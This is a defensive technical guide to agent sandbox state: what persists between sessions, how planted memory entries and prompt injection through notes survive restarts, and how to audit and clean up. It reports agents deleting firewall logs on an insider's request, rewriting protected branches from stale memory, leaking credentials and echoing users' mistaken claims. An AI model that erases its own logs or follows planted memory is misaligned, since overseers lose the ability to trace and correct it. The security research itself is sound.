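Long tasks are a better reason to keep state. Mackey estimates that 99% of agent runs in sandboxes need less than 15 minutes, but a task that takes days is likely to run into a crash or a time limit. Suppose crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, and each one destroys all unsaved work. A task that needs T hours of work then takes (e^(λT) − 1)/λ hours on average. At an average of one crash a day, a 72-hour task would take about 458 hours, or 19 days. If the agent saves its progress every hour, the average falls to about 74 hours. Sometimes the agent can save its progress by pushing a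 commit instead of saving the disk.

Mackey also points out that developers who expect a sandbox to keep no state set up storage buckets and databases outside it for their agents. This is probably his best security argument, because those services may be harder for an operator to check than a single disk.

Leaving idle sandboxes running has a different drawback: they keep using memory. In one coding run that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the sandbox's memory use rose by 469 MB in a burst and stayed at about 150 MB while the agent waited for the model. Twenty idle sandboxes like that would occupy about 3 GB. Vercel avoids this by saving the disk and stopping the machine, so the user's programs have to start again when the sandbox resumes.

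### Evidence that a wipe destroys

A reset can also prevent an operator from finding out what went wrong. Amazon never learned why one of its reused sandboxes was faulty, because the system deleted it before anyone examined it. OpenAI, by contrast, kept the storage of its compromised package store as evidence.

The disk may hold altered programs, downloaded files and a history of commands. Memory may hold things that never reached the disk, such as a script that a program fetched and ran directly. Without them, an operator might know that a credential leaked but not which program took it or what else it touched. If a session looks suspicious, the operator should therefore delay the wipe:

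1. Cut off the sandbox's network access, suspend it, and revoke its credentials.
2. Save the disk and, if the platform allows it, the memory.
3. Move the copy to an account that no agent can use.
4. Destroy the sandbox, and start the next session from a clean base image.

The copy may contain secrets and working malware, so only a few people should be able to read it, and it should have a deletion date. Nobody should start an ordinary session from it.

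A vendor's defaults may not preserve enough state. According to Vercel's *Persistence*, automatic snapshots contain only the filesystem, so anything in memory is lost. Deleting the sandbox doesn't delete its snapshots, which by default expire 30 days after their last use. However, Vercel recommends keeping only one snapshot if the user needs only the latest. An operator who follows this advice and immediately deletes older snapshots has no earlier disk to compare with a suspicious one.

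### Retained disks, volumes and outside records

Some services keep the whole disk. Others destroy the machine but keep a volume, a disk that exists separately from any machine and can be attached to one sandbox after another. An operator can also destroy both and keep only structured records of the agent's progress.

| Design | What remains | What a compromised session can pass on |
|---|---|---|
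| Retained disk (Sprites, Vercel) | The whole filesystem | Altered system programs, start-up scripts, saved tokens and project files |
| Disposable machine with a volume (Google's and AWS's designs) | The files in one folder | Altered code, packages and Git hooks in that folder, and any notes |
| Disposable machine with outside records | Entries in a database | False entries, and any text that a later agent might follow |

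A retained disk gives an attacker many places to hide a program. Sprites let users register programs that start again whenever the sandbox restarts, according to *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* (2026). This is useful for web servers, but malware could also use it to survive a restart. Sprites run the user's programs in an inner container, while the software that handles checkpoints and logs runs outside that container but in the same virtual machine. A program that escaped from the inner container might be able to alter the checkpoints and logs. Fly.io's preinstalled copy of Claude Code also creates checkpoints without asking, so the most recent one may already contain the attacker's changes.

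A volume limits the problem to one folder. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* describes a design in which deleting the sandbox detaches the volume without erasing it, and attaching it to a new sandbox takes several seconds. The new sandbox has clean system files, but a malicious package saved in the project folder is still there.

Who shares the volume also matters. Google's standard design gives each agent a private one. A collaborative mode lets several agents write to the same files, so a compromised session could affect others while they are still running. For agents that try different approaches to one problem, Google suggests a read-only template and a separate writable area for each agent.

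AWS offers a similar choice. According to AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime*, its managed storage is separate for each session, while file systems that customers attach are shared across sessions and agents. An AWS session can stop and resume many times, so separate storage doesn't mean that each run starts clean. Tarre (2026) reports in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* that AWS added a service in August that lets several agents share one session for up to 14 days. A compromised agent in such a session could have up to two weeks to influence the others.

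Storing state in records outside the sandbox gives an attacker the fewest opportunities. Zhang and colleagues' TenonAgent comes close to this design because it saves a record that links the agent's progress to particular file versions and settings. But it also keeps the agent's files, so its sandboxes can still pass altered code to later sessions. A stricter system would store only fields such as a file name, a commit and a test result, and get the code from the repository.

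Free text weakens this protection because it can contain instructions. Many agents save their progress in "plan files", which Mackey describes as prose that often serves as a badly encoded database. Replacing such a file with a real database would leave less room for prompt injection.

### Planted entries in agent memory

Agent memory is information that an agent saves for later sessions, such as a user's preferences or facts about a project. It serves much the same purpose as an instruction file in a repository, but agents often write it without anyone reviewing the change.

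*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* measures how easily an attacker can exploit this. Claw-like agents, such as OpenClaw, run continuously on a user's computer and keep their memory in text files. The study's benchmark includes 60 tasks on persistent state, which the researchers ran with five models on each of three platforms. Attackers' material could enter the agent's memory or settings through a document, a Skill or ordinary work. The researchers then restarted the agent's main program and held a harmless conversation to see whether the material had survived and changed the agent's behaviour.

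Attacks succeeded in 10% of the tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw and in 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex on NemoClaw. The other combinations fell in between. Newer models have since replaced both.

SeClaw, a hardened relative of OpenClaw, audits memory and can roll it back, but together these features reduced the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point. Across all 60 tasks, attacks succeeded an average of 45.3% of the time on SeClaw and 55.7% on OpenClaw. Almost all of that difference could come from six attacks that were impossible on SeClaw because its settings file has fewer options. With Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded more often on SeClaw (31.7%) than on OpenClaw (10%). An operator should therefore test a memory safeguard with the model it will protect.

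### Memories that repeat a user's mistake

Memory can also mislead an agent when nobody is attacking it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, in agents that save notes. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right, and the agent saves the user's method of keeping everything as a preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

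The researchers worded 100 claims in four ways and introduced them at four paces, giving the benchmark 1,600 tasks. They tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After the first conversation, they deleted its history and temporary data but kept the agent's notes. They then asked three neutral questions in a new conversation. The answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not.

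The notes may not have caused all of this difference. The agents chose what to save, and an agent that accepts a claim is more likely to save it and to repeat it later. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points. Newer models failed less often overall, but they still failed 40.8% of the time with a saved claim and 16.8% of the time without one.

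The agents also saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it in 38.8% of runs, for example by recording an opinion as a fact. In 25% of runs, they did not record that the claim came from the user.

Mao and colleagues tried several corrections with one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the failure rates when the later questions stayed on the same subject:

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
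|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Treating every note as unverified worked best, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many useful preferences the agent would then ignore.

A strong instruction not to save the claim also helped. In Hermes-Agent, it reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs and failures from 35.3% to 29.3%. If saved and unsaved claims had each kept their original failure rate, the drop in saving would have lowered failures only to about 33%, so the instruction probably had another effect, such as making the remaining notes more cautious.

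### StateWise and records that go out of date

A record that is true when an agent saves it can later become false. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 possible cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence that it no longer applied.

Suppose an agent remembers that a branch is unprotected, but the team has since protected it. The agent may try to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise checks the agent's memory before the action runs:

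1. It removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record matters.
2. It checks that record by reading the repository, or asks the developer if the answer is a matter of intent.
3. It corrects the record and keeps the old version with the evidence for the change.
4. The agent makes a new plan, and a separate check decides whether the new action can run.

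In this case, the agent opens a pull request instead. Peng and colleagues tested the method on 150 coding tasks, 25 of which required the agent to stop without acting:

| State of the agent's memory | Correct and safe result | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant record is correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| The record is false | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| The researchers removed the record | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| The record is false, but StateWise checks it | 93.3% | 0% |

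Removing a false record made the agent much safer but only slightly more useful, so wiping all memory has a drawback. StateWise also beat the agent with a correct record, so its extra checks and questions must have helped in ways other than repairing the record.

The repairs lasted across later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers reset the conversation and workspace after each task and kept only the memory. With StateWise, agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1% when the false record remained. The rate was also only 1% with a method that screened memory by its origin, presumably because a trusted source can still be out of date.

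These tests used one faulty record at a time and simulated the developers' answers. An attacker could plant two false records that support the same action. Removing just one might not change the agent's plan, so StateWise could miss both.

### Safeguards for state that an operator keeps

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recording who wrote each entry | Finding everything that came from a bad source | A trusted source can be wrong |
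| Expiry | Old facts and forgotten notes | A planted entry works until it expires |
| Separating data from instructions | Injected commands | False facts |
| Versioned rollback | Undoing known damage | Somebody has to notice the damage and choose an earlier version |
| Logs the agent can't edit | Finding out when and how an entry changed | They don't prevent the change |

The program that stores the memory should record each entry's author, because the models in Mao and colleagues' study often left out the source. It should also record what the agent had been reading, because if an agent saves a note after opening a stranger's bug report, the idea may have come from the report, and the label "written by the agent" would hide that.

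Vercel restarts a snapshot's 30-day expiry period whenever somebody uses it, and AWS deletes saved files after 14 days of inactivity. A poisoned disk in daily use would never expire under either rule. For memory, it is better to measure the expiry period from the last time a person or program confirmed the entry.

Separating data from instructions means storing facts in fields that the agent can consult but should not follow as instructions. This would not have stopped the planted false facts in Xie and colleagues' tests. Facts that a program can look up, such as whether a branch is protected, need to be checked again before an important action.

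Rollback is useful only if a good version still exists. It also discards any good work since that version, so restoring individual entries is usually better than restoring a whole disk.

Logs should go to a separate account where the sandbox can add lines but can't change or delete them. They also need filtering, because some attacks in the study of Claw-like agents exposed credentials by having the agent read its own log.

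An operator who can't add all five should probably start with authorship records and protected logs, because without them it is hard to know which entries to remove or which version to restore.

### Choosing what to keep for each type of task

An operator can take these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

| Question | What to keep | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Did the last session do anything suspicious? | A sealed copy for investigators only | Any |
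| Does the next session need only reviewed output? | The output | Bug fixes, tests, evaluations, release builds |
| Can short, checkable entries describe the progress? | Outside records | Large migrations, work through a queue |
| Does the next session need large or slow-to-produce files? | A private volume | Data analysis, long builds |
| Does one person need the whole machine, with no valuable secrets on it? | The whole disk | Personal prototypes |

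If every answer is "no", the operator should split the task or remove the valuable secrets before keeping anything.

Suppose a coding agent starts searching for credentials outside its project folder. The operator revokes its tokens, saves the sandbox's disk and memory, and then destroys the sandbox. The next session starts from a clean image and a commit made before the suspicious session.

For the 29 February bug, only the reviewed fix needs to be kept between sessions. Once someone has merged it, a later session can get it from the repository. A setup snapshot saves time, but nothing else on the agent's disk is worth keeping.

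Suppose a team wants to replace its date library in 600 files over a week. A database lists each file's status, commit and test result. The agent changes one file at a time, and a separate program runs the tests and updates the file's entry. A crash loses at most the work on one file. A compromised session could still push bad code, but it can't mark an untested file as finished.

An analysis of several years of sensor data might take four days and produce hundreds of gigabytes of intermediate results. The operator keeps these results on a private volume between sessions, loads the code from the repository at the start of each session, and gives the agent read-only access to the original data. A compromised session could falsify the intermediate results, so the operator recalculates a sample of them from the original data before using the conclusions.

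A retained disk suits a developer building a recipe app for herself with made-up data. She can install databases, leave for a week and carry on where she stopped. Mackey describes running a more sensitive app, which manages his children's devices, on a Sprite for a month. A compromised session there might gain control of those devices, so it would be safer to develop the app on the Sprite and run the finished version on a clean machine that the agent can't change.

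## Auditing a deployment and cleaning up surviving state

A team that decides to keep only reviewed code between sessions may still accidentally keep caches, notes and scheduled jobs. To find these, the team first lists every place a session can write, then tests the list by leaving harmless text in each place and searching for it later.

This section uses an invented company as its example. The company maintains the web application with the 29 February bug and runs 40 coding-agent sessions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. Each session gets a new virtual machine that starts from a setup snapshot.

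### Listing every place a session can write

The list should start from what the sandbox permits. The operator goes through the mounts, allowed network hosts, credentials and agent tools, and asks what a session could create or change with each. Agent logs are a weaker starting point. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several countries' agencies, warns that tools may act outside the part of the system the operator monitors.

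The operator then follows each write one step further. If a CI job or another agent reads what the session wrote, every place that reader can write to also belongs on the list. The invented company's list looks like this:

| Where a session can write | Who reads it | With what authority | How long it lasts | Who can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox's own disk | That session | The agent's own | Until teardown | The platform |
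| A pushed branch | Test jobs, reviewers, sessions started from the branch | Test jobs hold no secrets | Until somebody deletes it | Any developer |
| The `main` branch, after a merge | Every session, and developers' computers | Hooks run as commands, with the developer's own access on a laptop | Until a later commit removes it | Anyone who can merge |
| The setup snapshot, through packages listed on `main` | Every session | Installed programs run in the sandbox | 7 days | The platform team |
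| The cache for jobs on `main`, through an agent that sorts bug reports every night | The nightly release job | A token that can publish to customers | Until a week passes without use | Repository administrators |
| The agent's notes | The same developer's later sessions | Text the agent may follow | No limit | That developer |
| Session transcripts | Support staff | They can only read | 90 days | Log administrators |

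The authority column records the permissions of whatever reads the state, because a session with few permissions can still do harm by writing something that a more powerful job will run, as happened at Cline.

The last column can show that only an outside vendor can clear a particular place, which would slow any cleanup. It can also show that the agent can erase its own traces. In one of the agencies' fictional scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

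Lists like this go out of date. The agencies advise operators to keep a register of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. Operators can check tokens, webhooks and scheduled jobs the same way if they get the current list from each service.

### Planting markers and searching for them

The inventory records what the team believes about its systems. To check it, somebody can plant markers, which are random strings that appear nowhere else:

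1. Create a different marker for each place and record which one goes where.
2. Start an ordinary session with the agent's normal permissions and write each marker to its place, noting any write that the system refuses.
3. End the session in the usual way.
4. Search for every marker from a new session on the same project, a session on another project, a CI job on `main` and another user's account.
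5. Search again after each place's stated lifetime, to confirm that the marker has gone.
6. Delete the markers that remain.

A marker should contain no instructions and no real secrets. In a hook or build script, the marker can be a command that only prints the string, which shows whether the file survives and whether it runs.

Suppose the invented company finds most of its markers where it expected them, but the marker from the sandbox's own disk, which should have disappeared at teardown, turns up in another team's support ticket. The session had printed the file, which put the marker in the transcript. A weekly agent that nobody had listed reads the transcripts, summarises failed sessions and opens tickets, and the other team's coding agents read those tickets. If every place had held the same marker, the company would have known that something had leaked but not where the leak started.

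Researchers used the same technique to test agents in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They put fake credentials with unique markers into an agent's workspace, and a program then searched for them in nine output channels, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and log.

They also found that closing one channel can move a leak to another. On OpenClaw, agents wrote notifications as free text, and some models left the credentials out. SeClaw replaced the free text with a tool that had a required message field, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been leaving credentials out, began putting them in that field. After fixing one channel, an operator should search for every marker again, including in places the fix didn't touch.

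A second method is to compare the whole disk with a clean copy. In their study of agents that save users' mistaken claims, Mao and colleagues compared the agent's files with a frozen baseline after the first conversation and labelled each surviving item by its path. Sandman checks reused sandboxes in a similar way. A comparison can find files that nobody thought to look for, but it only works on storage the operator can read in full, whereas markers also work on outside services.

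### What a marker test can miss

Agents don't always save what they read. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved the user's claim in 18.4% of runs on OpenClaw and 58.9% on Hermes-Agent. If an agent saved a marker from a conversation at the lower rate, the operator would need 15 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it saved at least once. At the higher rate, four runs would be enough. The test should therefore use the same model and agent program as the real deployment.

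A service may also change the text. If an agent summarises a page before saving it, the summary may drop a random string but keep the meaning. A made-up product name in a believable sentence is more likely to survive than a row of digits. Compression and encryption can also hide a marker from a text search.

The most serious gap is a channel that nobody listed. The invented company found its support tickets only because it searched another team's account. It would have missed a channel that its test session never used, such as a cache that records the names of requested packages. Administrators can reduce this risk by inspecting each service's storage and request records directly and investigating any entry they can't explain.

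Even a complete search covers only what an agent can write with ordinary permissions, not what it could write after exploiting a vulnerability. It also can't detect a change in a model's weights or a copy of stolen data on someone else's computer. A clean result applies only to the configuration the team tested, so a new agent version, connector or vendor default is a reason to repeat the test.

### How many sessions a bad write reaches

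Once the operator knows how long each place keeps its contents, a short calculation gives the number of sessions that a bad write could affect:

sessions exposed = sessions per day × the shorter of lifetime and time to detection

Suppose the invented company takes 30 days to notice a problem:

| Bad write | Lifetime | Sessions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot kept for seven days | 7 days | 40 × 7 = 280 |
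| A snapshot kept for 12 hours | 0.5 days | 40 × 0.5 = 20 |
| A file committed to `main` | No limit | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |

The calculation assumes that every session reads the item, that sessions arrive at a steady rate, and that the team removes the item as soon as it finds it. If only a quarter of sessions read the item, the last figure falls to 300.

It also assumes that nothing renews the item. If the fault is in a package listed on `main`, each new snapshot installs the package again. The 12-hour snapshot then exposes 1,200 sessions instead of 20, because the fault lasts as long as `main` lists the package. Similarly, the release cache never expires, because the nightly job keeps using it.

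By the same formula, if the company detected problems in ten days instead of 30, the committed file would reach 400 sessions, but the seven-day snapshot would still reach 280. To reduce that number, the company would have to rebuild the snapshot more often or detect problems in less than a week.

Any exposed session may have written something harmful of its own, so the number of exposed sessions is also an estimate of the cleanup work. With 1,200 exposed sessions, the team may have to check 1,200 branches and sets of notes.

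#### Why authority can matter more than the count

The poisoned release cache reaches only one job a night, or 30 runs in 30 days, so the formula makes it look far less serious than the committed file.

A misleading instruction in the committed file that wastes ten minutes per session would waste 200 hours over 1,200 sessions. The release job, by contrast, holds a token that can publish to customers. If one poisoned run on the first night sends an altered version to 5,000 customers, and each spends an hour replacing passwords, they lose 5,000 hours in total.

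The company should therefore multiply each count by the harm that one reading could cause. These estimates will be rough, but precise enough to show that the release cache comes first.

### An order for cleaning up

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes the results that a response to a security incident should achieve. These include containing the incident, removing entry points and means of persistence, checking backups before restoring from them, and checking restored systems before using them. NIST no longer publishes detailed instructions for handling incidents because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations.

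For agent sandboxes, those results suggest this order:

1. Stop every trigger and writer. Pause running sandboxes, disable scheduled jobs and event triggers, and block merges.
2. Copy the evidence, including disks, memory, logs and the contents of any affected place on the inventory.
3. Revoke every credential that the affected sessions could have read or created.
4. Rebuild from a source older than the first bad write.
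5. Purge everything derived from the bad write, such as snapshots, caches and notes.
6. Repeat the marker test, then turn the triggers back on.

#### Stopping writers and keeping evidence

Some programs that write to persistent state are easy to overlook, such as the background program in Hermes-Agent that rewrites entries in the user's profile and the agent's memory. If an operator deletes a bad note while this program is running, the program may already have copied the text into another entry.

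A running program can also react to the cleanup. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The malware left a script on victims' machines that checked the victim's GitHub token every 60 seconds and erased the home directory if the token had been revoked, according to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026). A developer who followed the usual advice to revoke a stolen token immediately could therefore have lost their work and the evidence of the attack.

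Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* adds that the script ran as a background service and shut itself down after 24 hours. Stopping the service and then immediately revoking the token was safer than waiting, which would have given the attacker another day with a working token. In a disposable sandbox, the script would have disappeared at teardown, but it could survive on a retained disk or a developer's laptop. The malware also copied itself into `.claude` and `.vscode` folders, which can be copied to other machines through a repository.

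Published advice differs on whether to copy evidence before or after containment. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) calls for forensic copies before containment, which could leave a harmful agent running while someone copies its disk. But its playbook for poisoned agent memory calls for isolating the session first and then sending analysts a copy of the memory.

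Pausing the virtual machine mostly removes this conflict, because a paused machine can't write anything and its memory can still be copied. Under a playbook from AI Investigations (2026), operators kill the process only when nothing else can stop the harm. If the platform allows it, the operator should cut off the network and pause the machine at the same time, since a script like the one in the TanStack attack might treat a lost connection as a revoked token.

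Some organisations let an intruder continue in a sandbox to watch what they do. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems, and they advise consulting the legal department first. If the invented company watched an intruder without pausing other sessions, it would also expose 40 more sessions each day.

Investigators need the evidence to find the date of the first bad write. Without that date, they can't choose a clean source for the rebuild. Nelson and colleagues also recommend looking for signs of persistence on systems the attacker might have targeted, as well as those known to be affected, because the incident may otherwise continue elsewhere unnoticed. For agents, AI Investigations lists scheduled tasks, sub-agents, cloud deployments, new accounts or keys, webhooks, and anything committed or deployed during the incident.

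#### Revoking every credential together

In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from the GitHub automation of Trivy, a widely used open-source security scanner. Its maintainers disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced their credentials. According to *Trivy supply chain attack*, by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, the maintainers missed some credentials, which the attackers used to return on 19 March. The attackers published a malicious release and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting, investigating, defending against Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) also attributes the second attack to access left over from the first.

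Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* also notes that the maintainers replaced the credentials over a few days, so the attacker could have used an old token that still worked to read the new secrets. Nobody has shown that this happened, but because it is possible, an operator should revoke all the old credentials before putting any new ones where an old one gives access to them. This causes an outage, which is easier to bear for a team that has already paused its jobs.

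Revocation can also fail even when the operator has revoked every token. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a component with broad access, and an agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions. The operator should therefore restart services that cache permissions before testing the old credentials, as Cline now does.

#### Rebuilding the source and purging what came from it

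The operator should identify the clean source by its exact commit, because an attacker may have moved the version tags, as happened with Trivy.

Rolling machine images and snapshots back to a date before the first bad write loses little, but doing the same to a repository could discard a month of good work. The hypothetical company can instead remove the bad change from `main`, keep the other commits, and review every change since that date to hooks, instruction files, packages and build scripts. This is less certain than returning fully to the old commit, because an exposed session could also have hidden something in ordinary code.

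Then the operator has to remove the copies. In the TanStack attack, the attacker poisoned GitHub's build caches and obtained short-lived publishing credentials from inside the release process, without stealing an npm password or token. Replacing npm tokens would not have removed a poisoned cache entry. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for poisoned documents, the operator also rebuilds the search index after reviewers clean the documents, because an agent may retrieve text through the index instead of reading the originals.

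At the invented company, the copies include the setup snapshot, the release cache and any notes that exposed sessions saved. Branches that developers created from `main` during the 30 days also still contain the bad file.

#### What happens in the wrong order

Suppose the committed file is a package list to which an agent added a harmful package. The table compares two ways of cleaning up on the morning the company discovers it:

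| Time | Wrong order | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The team deletes the snapshot | The team pauses all sessions and jobs |
| 09:36 | A new session rebuilds the snapshot from `main`, including the harmful package | The team copies the evidence and revokes credentials |
| 10:00 | The team removes the package from `main` | The team removes the package from `main` |
| 10:30 | The team declares the incident over | The team deletes the snapshot and caches, then runs the marker test |
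| The next seven days | Up to 280 more sessions start with the package installed | Sessions start from a clean snapshot |

At 40 sessions a day, a new one starts every 36 minutes on average, so after deleting the snapshot the team has little time to fix its source before the next session. Both teams delete the snapshot and correct the repository. The first team's repository looks clean afterwards, which makes the remaining problem harder to notice.

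#### Testing the result

The final test should search for the harmful package to check whether the team removed it everywhere. It should also look for new markers, which show whether a session could still use the same path, as OpenAI's agents could after the company's first cleanup in July 2026.

The company can restart its jobs once both searches find nothing. It should search again a week later, after the snapshot has expired and the platform has built a new one, because any fault the team missed in the source would reappear then.

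It is better to practise all this before an incident. The agencies recommend testing procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent compromise, and the Coalition for Secure AI suggests quarterly discussion exercises. For a realistic drill, one person can commit a marker to a test project and let it spread to the snapshot and caches. Colleagues who don't know where it started then have to find and remove every copy. The time they take to notice the marker can replace the assumed 30 days in the exposure calculation, though people who expect a drill will probably notice it sooner than they would a real attack.
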